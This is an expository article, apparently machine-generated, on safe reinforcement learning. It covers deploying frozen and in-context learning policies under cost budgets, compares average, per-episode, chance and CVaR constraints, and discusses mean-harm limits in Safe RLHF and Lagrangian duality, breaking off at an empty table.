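# Safe Deployment of Fixed Learned Policies Under an Average Cost Limit

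## What does it mean to deploy a frozen policy under a cost budget?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that takes the current situation as input and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. Most current policies are neural networks, which store what they have learned in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A frozen policy is one whose parameters stay fixed throughout deployment.

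In safe reinforcement learning, a policy collects reward and also incurs cost, which stands for collisions, wear, spent fuel or whatever else the user wants to limit. The user sets a budget, and the policy should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its cost within that budget. Most methods enforce the budget during training. With a frozen policy, the budget has to hold after training, when the parameters no longer change and the robot may face a task the policy wasn't trained on.

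### A robot on a dark grid

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses a test environment called SafeDarkRoom, a 9-by-9 grid with one goal cell and 25 obstacle cells. The robot starts at the centre and perceives only its own position, so it discovers an obstacle by stepping on it. Each step onto an obstacle incurs a cost of 1. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, which otherwise ends after 30 steps. The robot makes 50 attempts on the same grid.

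The robot's position is called the *state*, and a move to a neighbouring cell is an *action*. One attempt is an *episode*. The rewards of an episode add up to its *return*, which is 0 or 1 here, and the costs add up to the *episode cost*. The *budget* $\delta$ is the largest episode cost the user allows. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) consists of the states, the actions, the starting position, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, a cost function, a time limit and a budget. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

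The reward and cost functions define the goal and the obstacles, which are not part of the state. Each grid layout is therefore a separate CMDP, and a new task for the robot, even though the cells and moves are the same.

Suppose the budget is 2. A robot that hits three obstacles on its way to the goal ends the episode with a return of 1 and a cost of 3, which is one unit over budget. A robot that moves back and forth between two clear cells until time runs out stays within budget with a cost of 0, but it never reaches the goal and its return is 0. A CMDP ranks policies by return, but only those that stay within the budget. A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward at every collision, but would then have to decide how many collisions one arrival at the goal is worth, which a budget makes unnecessary.

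The policy or the environment may be random, so a CMDP limits the *expected* episode cost, the mean over all the ways an episode could go. Single episodes may still exceed the budget. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) limits the average of these expected costs over a deployment run of $K$ consecutive episodes on one task, so low-cost later episodes can make up for a high-cost early one. The policy also receives its remaining budget as an input, which is $\delta$ minus the cost already incurred in the current episode. For example, a robot that starts with a budget of 5 and incurs a cost of 3 from three obstacles has 2 left. The remaining budget resets to 5 at the start of the next episode.

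A robot exploring an unfamiliar layout has to stay within its cost budget during the exploration as well as after it. Moeini and colleagues stress that this differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, where a policy usually runs on the task it was built for. As a rough estimate, if the 25 obstacles were evenly scattered over the 80 cells around the start, four steps onto unexplored cells would cost $4 \times 25/80 = 1.25$ on average, which already exceeds a budget of $\delta = 1$. Yet the robot can only learn whether a cell is clear by stepping on it and risking that cost.

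### Parameters, context and task

Once training ends, three things could still change, and talk of a policy "adapting" easily runs them together.

The parameters $\theta$ are the learned numbers inside the network. Ordinary online learning updates them after new experience, but a frozen policy keeps the same $\theta$ at every step of deployment. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) includes this condition in its definition of the field.

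The context is the record of earlier states, actions, rewards and costs that a frozen policy may read as input. At step $t$ of episode $k$ it holds every earlier episode and the part of the current one that has already happened:

$$H_t^k = (\tau_1, \dots, \tau_{k-1}, \tau_k^t),$$

where $\tau_j$ is the complete record of episode $j$ and $\tau_k^t$ the unfinished record of episode $k$. The context grows with every step. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, keep it when one episode ends and the next begins, and clear it between deployment runs.

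The task is the CMDP itself, which in the example is the layout of the goal and obstacles. It stays the same throughout a deployment run but may differ in the next. This is an assumption about the world, and freezing the network doesn't guarantee it. Run and Ding survey what goes wrong when the task changes midway. If someone moved the obstacles after episode 20, the record of those twenty episodes would describe the old grid, and a policy that relied on it could steer onto obstacles *because* of its experience.

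*In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) lists a retained external artifact, alongside context and parameters, as a place where adaptation can be stored. According to *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), language-model agents reuse their own reflections, extracted insights and workflows in this way. These notes summarize past interaction and the model reads them as input, so they count as context here.

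### How episode 10 can differ from episode 1

A memoryless policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S_t)$ assigns action probabilities based only on the current state, here the position $S_t$. In a given cell, those probabilities are the same in episode 50 as in episode 1, whatever happened in between. This can be enough if the policy was trained on the same layout, because its parameters may already encode a good route. On a new layout, it can hit the same obstacle in episode after episode because its input contains no record of earlier collisions.

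A policy with context is $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S_t^k, H_t^k)$. In episode 1, the context $H_t^k$ is empty or nearly so. By episode 10, it might record that the step east from the start cost 1, that the two cells to the north were clear, and that episode 7 ended with a reward in the top left corner. Given this longer input, the same network can now put most of its probability on the northern route, even though the function it computes has not changed.

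This is called in-context reinforcement learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to two groups working in 2016, one led by Duan and the other by Wang, and credits Laskin and colleagues with coining the term in 2023. The survey uses "in-context improvement" for the expected rise in performance as information about the task accumulates in the context.

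Developers teach a network to use its context by training it on many tasks, so that no single route works for all of them and the network does well only if it uses its history. They have two main methods. In *algorithm distillation*, they record an ordinary learning algorithm as it improves on each task, then train the network to predict the next action from everything that came before. The network imitates the whole course of learning, including the early mistakes, and may learn to improve in the same way. In *reinforcement pretraining*, they train the network directly for reward over many tasks, with its own history as input. Moeini and colleagues used reinforcement pretraining for their safe policy and gave the network room for 1,500 steps of history in SafeDarkRoom. This is exactly 50 episodes of 30 steps, so no part of a run has to be dropped.

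It is less certain how such a network works internally. The common hypothesis is that its forward pass, the single sweep of computation from input to action, carries out some reinforcement learning algorithm on the context. The survey by Moeini and colleagues also gives a more modest explanation for the early systems: the network identifies the training task most similar to the current one and acts as if it were doing that task. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) raises a related doubt about frozen language models that read their past attempts and scores as text. It argues that this form of in-context reinforcement learning is closer to ordinary in-context learning, where a model follows examples in its input, than to reinforcement learning. The difference matters for a cost budget because a network that matches new layouts to familiar ones may have little basis for choosing actions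 when a layout resembles none of them.

A growing context does not ensure better behaviour either. When Kwon and colleagues tested their distilled policies on unseen versions of the dark grid, return rose and cost fell over the episodes. Moeini and colleagues had earlier tried a policy distilled from the histories of a safe learning algorithm on Ant, a simulated walking robot that incurs cost above a speed limit. There, the growing context made the policy's behaviour worse, with episode cost rising and return falling.

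Fine-tuning stores experience in the parameters $\theta$ instead of the context. After some episodes, an optimiser computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would have improved the result, and shifts the parameters accordingly. Safe meta-reinforcement learning trains a network so that a few such shifts suffice on a new task. The two methods of this kind that Moeini and colleagues use for comparison adapt in this way and carry no record from one episode to the next. What a fine-tuned network learns from a collision therefore stays in $\theta$ after the run, whereas a frozen policy loses it when someone clears the context.

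A recent method by Kwon and colleagues is a borderline case of a frozen policy. It adds a single adjustable number, a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, to a distilled policy. The higher $\lambda$ is, the less likely the policy is to choose actions with a high predicted cost. After each episode, a fixed formula raises $\lambda$ if the episode went over budget and lowers it, but never below zero, if the episode came in under budget. The trained weights do not change. The policy is still frozen by the definition used here, because $\lambda$ depends only on the budget and the costs of earlier episodes, and the whole system remains a fixed rule from history to action.

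That argument also applies to learning algorithms, though, since a learning algorithm together with its starting parameters is a fixed rule from history to action. Moeini and colleagues make the converse point in their survey, that a history-dependent policy "effectively functions as an RL algorithm". Freezing alone therefore does not guarantee behaviour that learning agents could never show. It restricts where experience may accumulate, allowing it in a record that people can inspect and erase, and in the case of $\lambda$ in one number whose role is known, but never in the learned weights.

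### Reasons to freeze, and the price

Moeini and colleagues give several reasons why parameter updates at test time may not be feasible. Gradients may be unavailable. Updates can need careful tuning of settings such as step size, which is hard to do on a new task in the field. Fine-tuning also risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. Finally, a system that adapts through context only needs to run the network forwards (inference), while further training also needs a backward pass, which takes a lot of memory and computation for large networks.

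These are mostly engineering reasons. Forgetting is the closest to a safety reason, since a robot fine-tuned for speed on one grid could in principle forget how to avoid obstacles. But a developer with plenty of memory, well-chosen settings and a backup of the old parameters would have less reason to freeze the policy.

A drawback of freezing a policy is that it can respond to trouble only in ways it learned in training. Kwon and colleagues describe a distilled policy that exceeds its budget in one episode. The overspending appears in its context, but the policy can correct the next episode only as far as it learned to do so in training. If the training histories never showed what to do with a small budget, the policy may not learn this even after fifty high-cost episodes.

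Freezing may help most with cost by letting developers test the exact policy that will run. Kwon and colleagues ran the same parameters through 15 deployments on every test task and cleared the context before each one, so every run started from the same policy with no record of earlier runs. If an agent updates its parameters during one job and keeps the changes for the next, the old test results describe parameters it no longer has. An operator could mostly avoid this problem by restoring the tested parameters before each job. Even for a frozen policy, test runs provide only statistical evidence, and they don't cover layouts unlike all those in the test.

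The policy's parameters are known and fixed. The task may be one the policy was trained on or a new one, and the context will fill with whatever happens during deployment. What can anyone guarantee about the policy's cost under these conditions?

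## What exactly is maximised, and what does an average over episodes allow?

Anyone who promises that a policy will stay within budget has to specify which cost the promise covers. Kwon and colleagues state the problem for a deployment run as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[G(\tau_1) + \dots + G(\tau_K)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[G_c(\tau_1) + \dots + G_c(\tau_K)\big]}{K} \le \delta .$$

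$K$ is the number of episodes, 50 on the dark grid, and $G(\tau_k)$ and $G_c(\tau_k)$ are the return and the cost of episode $k$. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the mean over everything random while the deployed policy $\pi$ runs: the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's transitions. From the second episode on, the context is random too, because it depends on earlier episodes, which vary from run to run. For example, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_{10})]$ is the mean cost of the tenth episode over many imagined runs on the same grid, each starting with an empty context.

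Multiplying both sides of the constraint by $K$ gives an expected cost of at most $K\delta$ for the whole run. With $\delta = 2$, the robot may hit up to 100 obstacles on average over 50 episodes, and the constraint does not restrict when it hits them.

Moeini and colleagues maximise the same sum of returns but limit each episode separately:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_c(\tau_k)] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \dots, K .$$

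This is a *per-episode constraint*, while Kwon and colleagues use an *average constraint*.

### Ten episodes under both constraints

If each of $K$ numbers is at most $\delta$, their mean is too, so a policy that meets the per-episode constraint also meets the average one. The reverse is false. Suppose the budget is 2 and a policy learns from its context over ten episodes, with these expected costs:

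| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 8 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The costs add up to 18.5, so the average is 1.85 and the policy meets the average constraint. It breaks the per-episode constraint in the first three episodes, and the cost in the first is four times the limit.

The average constraint becomes looser for any single episode as the run gets longer. Costs are never negative in the formulation by Kwon and colleagues, so one episode can cost at most $K\delta$, the allowance for the whole run. That allowance is 20 over 10 episodes and 100 over 50. A robot that stood on an obstacle for all 30 steps of an episode would incur a cost of 30. In a 50-episode run, it could do this in the first three episodes, for a total of 90, and still meet the constraint if the other 47 episodes cost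 no more than 10 in total.

The average also depends on the run reaching its planned end. If an operator stops the ten-episode run after episode 3, the expected total cost is 14.5, or 4.8 per episode, because the low-cost episodes meant to offset the high-cost ones never take place.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the cost measures. An owner who pays for fuel and wear at the end of a job has little reason to care which episodes they came from. But if the cost measures collisions with people, safe episodes don't make up for dangerous ones.

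Where costs do add up, the looser constraint can be useful. Suppose a robot earns nothing until it finds the goal, which takes a single-episode search that costs 6. The search episode and every later episode each earn a reward of 1, and the later episodes cost nothing. With ten episodes and a budget of 2, the average constraint lets the robot search in the first episode, giving a total return of 10 and an average cost of 0.6.

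Under the per-episode constraint, the robot can't search with certainty in episode 1, because the expected cost would be 6. It can search with probability 1/3, which lowers the expected cost to exactly 2. If it hasn't searched yet, it can do so with probability 1/2 in episode 2 and with certainty in episode 3. The search is then equally likely to happen in each of the three episodes, so the expected total return is $(10 + 9 + 8)/3 = 9$. No policy does better under this constraint, since the robot can search in any one episode with probability at most 1/3.

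The tighter constraint lowers the return by one unit here and achieves less than it seems to, because every run still contains one episode with a cost of 6. The policy only varies the position of that episode from run to run.

The two groups also report different quantities. Moeini and colleagues plot the *highest* episode cost in a run against the requested budget, and find that nearly all episodes of their method stay within it. Kwon and colleagues plot the *average* episode cost. Their method builds on a policy by Moeini and colleagues. On two simulated robots, it incurred more cost than that policy at first and less from the second or third episode on, an early difference that a plot of run averages can hide.

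### When the two constraints coincide

Take a frozen memoryless policy on a fixed task, where every episode starts from the same distribution $p_0$. The probability that episode $k$ follows a particular course $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_T)$ is

$$P(\tau_k = \tau) = p_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The episode number $k$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so all $K$ episodes have the same distribution and the same expected cost, $J_c$. Their average expected cost is therefore also $J_c$, and both constraints reduce to $J_c \le \delta$.

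The argument still holds if the policy takes as input the current episode's history and remaining budget, because both reset between episodes. It also covers frozen networks whose internal memory resets between episodes, as Moeini and colleagues say happens in some meta-reinforcement learning methods. On a fixed task with a fixed starting distribution, the two constraints can differ only if context carries over from one episode to the next.

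### Expected cost and realised cost

If an episode costs 30 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, its expected cost is 3. A memoryless policy with such episodes meets a budget of 3 under either constraint, although no episode costs 3.

Two other measures describe what the mean leaves out. The *violation rate* is the share of episodes whose realised cost exceeds the budget, here 10%. The *excess cost* is the mean overspend, with episodes inside the budget counted as zero, here $0.1 \times (30 - 3) = 2.7$. A policy that costs 4 in half of its episodes and 2 in the rest also has a mean of 3, but its violation rate is 50% and its excess cost is only 0.5. The first policy exceeds the budget less often but has the larger excess cost, so a user who cares about realised costs still has to decide which measure matters more. The discussion of methods that filter a frozen policy's actions includes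 measured cases in which mean cost and violation rate disagree.

Averaging over a run doesn't remove the problem either. If the policy with the rare cost of 30 runs for 50 independent episodes, its realised average exceeds 3 whenever six or more of them go wrong, which happens in about 38% of runs. More than a third of users therefore see an average above their budget, even though the policy meets the average constraint exactly. This is possible because the constraint limits the mean over all possible runs, while each user sees only one run.

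A limit on the mean does give some protection against very costly episodes. When costs can't be negative, Markov's inequality states that

$$P(G_c \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[G_c]}{a}$$

for any positive $a$. A mean of 3 therefore limits the chance of a cost of 30 or more to 10%. The example above is exactly this worst case. The inequality gives no help if costs can be negative, as they can in some work on language models.

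Moeini and colleagues' formula limits expected cost, but their training algorithm is stricter. It penalises each recorded episode whose *realised* cost exceeded the budget, and adjusts the weight of the penalty according to the realised excess. Training therefore discourages rare high-cost episodes, although the stated constraint would still permit them in deployment.

### Averages over tasks and over steps

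The expectation in the formula refers to one task, but published results usually average over many. Kwon and colleagues report means over 100 test tasks, and in some of their results the budget also varies between tasks.

Suppose 95 test tasks have an average episode cost of 1 and the other five have an average of 20. The mean over tasks is 1.95, just inside a budget of 2. A plot would show a standard error of only about 0.4, but this measures how precisely the experiment estimated the mean. The standard deviation across tasks is ten times larger. An operator whose building resembles one of the five high-cost layouts would incur an average cost of about 20 per episode, because low costs on other tasks reduce only the mean that the developer reports.

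An average over steps differs again. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, distinguish episodic tasks, which end, from continuing tasks such as robotic locomotion, which have no natural end. For continuing tasks they use the long-run average reward per step. With cost in place of reward, their definition becomes

$$\rho_c(\pi) = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

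Cost per step can rank policies differently from cost per episode. A robot that reaches the goal in 6 steps with one collision has a cost of 1 per episode and about 0.17 per step. A robot that wanders for 30 steps with two collisions has a cost of 2 per episode but only about 0.07 per step. A limit on cost per step would favour the second robot.

A finite learning phase also has no effect on the average in the limit. If a policy incurs high costs in its first thousand steps and none afterwards, its long-run average cost is zero. In a run of 50 episodes, by contrast, the first episode has a weight of one fiftieth.

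Many algorithms discount cost, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later costs weigh less. Zhang and Ross observe that most successful deep reinforcement learning algorithms optimise a discounted sum even though benchmarks usually measure the plain total. The longer the episode, the less a limit on discounted cost restricts the plain cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 30 steps, a collision on the last step still counts as 0.75, so a discounted cost of at most $\delta$ keeps the plain cost below $1.34\,\delta$. Over 1,000 steps, the factor of 1.34 rises to more than 20,000, and the discounted limit gives practically no protection against late costs.

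### Stricter limits and their price

A *chance constraint* limits how often an episode may exceed the budget:

$$P(G_c(\tau_k) > \delta) \le \varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the policy that costs 30 in one episode out of ten fails the chance constraint. But the constraint ignores the size of an overspend, so a policy that costs 1,000 in one episode out of a hundred passes, despite a mean cost of 10. A chance constraint is therefore not simply a tighter limit on the mean, and a user who wants to control both the mean cost and how often episodes overspend needs both constraints.

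*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes size into account. At level $\alpha$, it is the mean cost of the costliest share $\alpha$ of episodes. A formula that also covers ties is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(G_c - \eta,\, 0)\big] \right\},$$

where the best $\eta$ is the cost at which the costliest share begins. For the policy that costs 30 one time in ten, the CVaR is 30 at $\alpha = 10\%$ and 15 at $\alpha = 20\%$, since half of the costliest fifth then costs nothing. CVaR is never below the mean. If it is at most $\delta$, the expected cost is within budget and at most a share $\alpha$ of episodes exceeds it.

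Such limits usually reduce the return. Suppose a user chooses randomly between two policies at the start of each episode, with a fixed probability of picking the fast one. The fast policy has an expected return of 10 and incurs a cost of 30 with probability 0.1, otherwise none. The slow policy has a return of 8 and always incurs a cost of 2. The cost budget is 3.

| Limit | Highest probability of the fast policy | Expected return |
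|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 3 | 100% | 10 |
| At most 5% of episodes above 3 | 50% | 9 |
| CVaR at 10% at most 3 | 3.6% | 8.07 |
| No episode above 3 | 0% | 8 |

The CVaR limit in this example is almost as restrictive as a ban on overspending.

Both alternatives are also harder to train for. The violation rate doesn't change when an episode's cost falls from 30 to 10, so a method that optimises it directly gets no signal from partial progress. CVaR does reflect such progress, but only for episodes in the tail. At $\alpha = 5\%$, that is five of every 100 episodes a developer records.

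The best action may also depend on how much cost the policy has already incurred. If two robots stand on the same cell, one that has hit nothing can risk hitting an obstacle without going over budget, but one that has used up its budget cannot. A policy under either limit therefore benefits from seeing its remaining budget, as the policies of both groups already do.

### Harm averaged over prompts

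In one case from language-model training, researchers limited the mean cost because a stricter limit was too hard to enforce. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on people's judgements of its responses. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) splits these judgements between two models. A reward model scores how helpful a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is, and a cost model $C(x, y)$ scores how harmful it is, with positive values for harmful responses and negative values for harmless ones.

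They first write down the goal that $C(x, y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every response the model could give. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible responses, they replace it with a limit on the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y}[C(x, y)] + d \le 0 .$$

The margin $d$ is meant to control how likely harmful responses are. A larger $d$ pushes the mean further below zero.

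Each response corresponds to an episode and each prompt to a separate task, so this is an average over tasks. A harmful answer to one user does not help the model give another user a safe one, so the usual defence of averaging over episodes, that early costs yield knowledge the policy uses later, does not apply.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation". In its example, a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The mean is −2.5, so the model meets a cost limit of zero even though half of its responses are harmful. Negative costs make the problem worse than on the grid, where an episode without collisions frees at most $\delta$ for other episodes, because a single very cautious refusal can offset several harmful answers.

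To fix this, they replace $C$ in the penalty with $\max(C, 0)$, which sets negative costs to zero. The mean of $\max(C, 0)$ is the excess cost over a budget of zero, and it is zero only if the model never gives a harmful response. In each training batch, the algorithm trains on the harmless responses for helpfulness alone and applies the cost penalty only to the harmful ones. The penalty's weight rises with every harmful response up to a cap and never falls.

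Peng and colleagues tested this on two language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, and compared it with Safe RLHF. A cost model scored responses to one set of prompts, and GPT-4 judged responses to a largely different set.

| Model and training | Mean cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
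| Alpaca-7B, rectified penalty | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, rectified penalty | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The rows for Safe RLHF support the objection. On Llama3.2-3B, the mean cost is well below zero, yet the cost model still rates nearly a quarter of the responses as harmful. In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model that already met the limit on the mean, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under that limit did not improve safety, but training with the rectified penalty reduced the number of unsafe responses.

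It is less clear how much of the gain comes from ending compensation itself. On Llama3.2-3B, the rectified penalty also greatly lowered the mean cost, so the model became safer by the old measure too. The Alpaca-7B comparison separates the two effects better, because the mean cost barely changed while the share of harmful responses fell from 9.4% to 3.9%. But that comparison used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already released, so other differences in training may have contributed. Some harmful responses remained in every case, so training approached the stricter constraint, as Peng and colleagues state it, but did not meet it.

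Helpfulness rose slightly with the rectified penalty on both models and fell with Safe RLHF. A stricter constraint can't raise the best achievable return, so the difference must come from how the two methods train. A likely reason is that Safe RLHF's penalty also applies to responses that are already harmless and rewards the model for making them even more cautious.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that a limit on the mean can miss rare catastrophes. They instead constrain the whole distribution of costs through first-order stochastic dominance. By this criterion, one cost distribution is better than another if its chance of exceeding any given threshold is no higher. This amounts to a chance constraint at every possible budget at once, relative to a comparison distribution. A weighted version controls a family of risk measures that includes CVaR.

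Safe RLHF sets a limit on a model's mean harm but gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee. Because this guarantee covers only the mean, a model could meet the limit with high confidence and still give harmful answers to some prompts.

All of these methods change the model's weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the base model frozen and adjusts the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its response.

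### A maximum for a task nobody has seen

The formula by Kwon and colleagues maximises over policies, using the expected returns and costs for a particular task. If a given grid has a clear route to the goal, the solution is usually a policy that takes that route from its first step and never needs to explore. A developer can't train that policy for an unfamiliar grid, because the parameters are fixed before anyone knows where the obstacles are.

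On a known task, the average constraint allows no more return than the per-episode one. Any policy that meets the average constraint over $K$ episodes can be turned into one that meets the per-episode constraint and has the same expected total return. Before each real episode, the new policy picks a number $k$ between 1 and $K$ at random and simulates episodes 1 to $k - 1$ on the known model of the task. It then acts as the original policy would in episode $k$, with the simulated record as its context. The expected cost of each real episode is therefore the original run's average, which is at most $\delta$, and the expected return is the original average return. In the earlier search example, the average constraint allows an extra unit of return only because the robot doesn't know where the goal is.

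To describe the developer's actual choice, the formula needs a symbol for the task. Let $M$ be a task drawn from a distribution $P$, and let $\bar{C}_\theta(M)$ be the average expected episode cost over a run on $M$ with parameters $\theta$. The developer then solves

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\, M}[G(\tau_k)]\right]$$

under a limit on $\bar{C}_\theta(M)$, and has to decide how that limit treats different tasks. It could apply to the mean over tasks, $\mathbb{E}_{M}[\bar{C}_\theta(M)] \le \delta$, which allows cheap layouts to offset expensive ones. It could require $\bar{C}_\theta(M) \le \delta$ on every task, or allow a small share $\varepsilon$ of tasks to exceed the budget.

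Moeini and colleagues come closer to this problem by maximising over $\theta$ and specifying that the test episodes come from a CMDP that was not available in pretraining. But their formula has no distribution over tasks either, so it doesn't specify which of these limits a policy has to meet. This choice doesn't arise if the policy runs only on the task it was trained on, because the developer then knows $M$ when choosing $\theta$ and can solve the formula as written.

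## What is guaranteed if the policy is frozen on the task it was trained on?

When a developer deploys a memoryless policy on its training task, with the same starting distribution in every episode, the average and per-episode constraints coincide. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le \delta ,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ are the expected return and the expected cost of one episode. Once a developer has a policy that solves this and saves it, deployment raises no further question about its expected cost. The trouble is that common training algorithms don't necessarily end on such a policy, and many of their theorems are about something other than the network that the developer saves.

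### The best policy for a known task

Suppose every episode has a single step. The robot can take a safe action, with a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, or a risky action, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 10. The budget is 3. If the robot takes the risky action with probability $q$, its expected return and expected cost are both $10q$, so the best choice within the budget is $q = 0.3$, with an expected return of 3.

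Of the two deterministic policies, always playing safe earns no reward, and always taking the risk exceeds the budget by 7. In ordinary reinforcement learning some deterministic policy is always optimal, but with a budget the best policy may have to choose at random. Even the optimal policy in this example incurs a cost of 10 in 30% of episodes.

Longer episodes need more bookkeeping. The *occupancy measure* $x(s,a)$ of a policy is the expected number of times per episode that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. With the step number counted as part of the state, so that the time limit causes no difficulty, the whole problem becomes a linear programme:

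$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le \delta$$

$$\text{and} \quad \sum_{a} x(s',a) = p_0(s') + \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s' .$$

The last line is a balance equation. The robot acts in state $s'$ as often as it starts there or arrives there from elsewhere. A solver finds the best $x$, and the policy follows from it by division:

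$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')} .$$

Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard reference for this theory. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) gives the corresponding programme for tasks that never end, where $x$ is the long-run share of steps instead of a count.

Every policy, including one that reads a context, has an occupancy measure that satisfies the balance equations, so the memoryless policy the programme returns is at least as good as any other. For a dark grid with a known layout and four moves per cell, the programme has $81 \times 4 \times 30 = 9{,}720$ unknowns, which is a small problem for a modern solver. But the developer has to know every transition probability, and a robot that sees through a camera has far too many states to list.

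### Turning the budget into a price

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually avoid the linear programme and put a price on cost instead. The *Lagrangian* is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \delta\big),$$

where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price of one unit of cost. For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising $L$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $r - \lambda c$, which any standard algorithm can attempt.

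Let $d(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ at a given price. A policy within the budget never loses from the second term, so $d(\lambda)$ is at least as high as the best return within the budget. The lowest $d(\lambda)$ over all prices is the closest such bound, and its distance from the true optimum is the *duality gap*. In the one-step example,

$$L = 10(1 - \lambda)\,q + 3\lambda, \qquad d(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 10 - 7\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \le 1 \\ 3\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \ge 1. \end{cases}$$

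The minimum is 3, at $\lambda = 1$. This equals the best return within the budget, so the gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero for any discounted CMDP with bounded rewards and costs that satisfies *Slater's condition*. This condition requires some policy to have an expected cost strictly below the budget. The margin $\xi$ is the difference between the budget and that policy's expected cost, and it is 3 in the example because the safe action has zero cost.

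The result isn't obvious, because expected return is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities. Suppose one policy always turns left and another always turns right. A robot that averages their probabilities at every junction will turn once each way in half of all two-junction trips, following a route that neither policy ever takes. In contrast, the average of two occupancy measures is always the occupancy measure of some policy. Paternain and colleagues use this to show that the best achievable return is a concave function of the budget, which together with Slater's condition implies a zero gap. In the example, this function is a straight line up to a budget of 10. Its slope of 1 is the optimal Lagrange multiplier, meaning that each extra unit of budget adds one unit of return.

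The theorem assumes a single, fixed set of transition probabilities. A developer may instead know only a range for them and want the policy to stay within the cost limit in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the duality gap is positive and closes only when the range shrinks to a single value. The worst-case probabilities can differ for return and cost, so one occupancy measure no longer describes both. The theorem may therefore not apply to a familiar task if there is even slight uncertainty about its transition probabilities.

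### Training that swings around the optimum

When the duality gap is zero, the optimal multiplier gives the best achievable return but does not necessarily determine the policy. At $\lambda = 1$, the risky action is worth $10 - 10 = 0$ after the penalty, the same as the safe one. Every value of $q$ therefore maximises the Lagrangian, and an algorithm that breaks the tie in favour of one action ends up with a cost of 0 or 10.

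Training also has to find the price. In the usual method, *dual descent*, the algorithm computes a best policy for the current $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ if that policy goes over budget and lowers it otherwise:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - \delta)\big).$$

With a step size of $\eta = 0.1$, the price rises by 0.7 after a risky policy and falls by 0.3 after a safe one. Starting at 0.7 and breaking ties in favour of safety gives this sequence:

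| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
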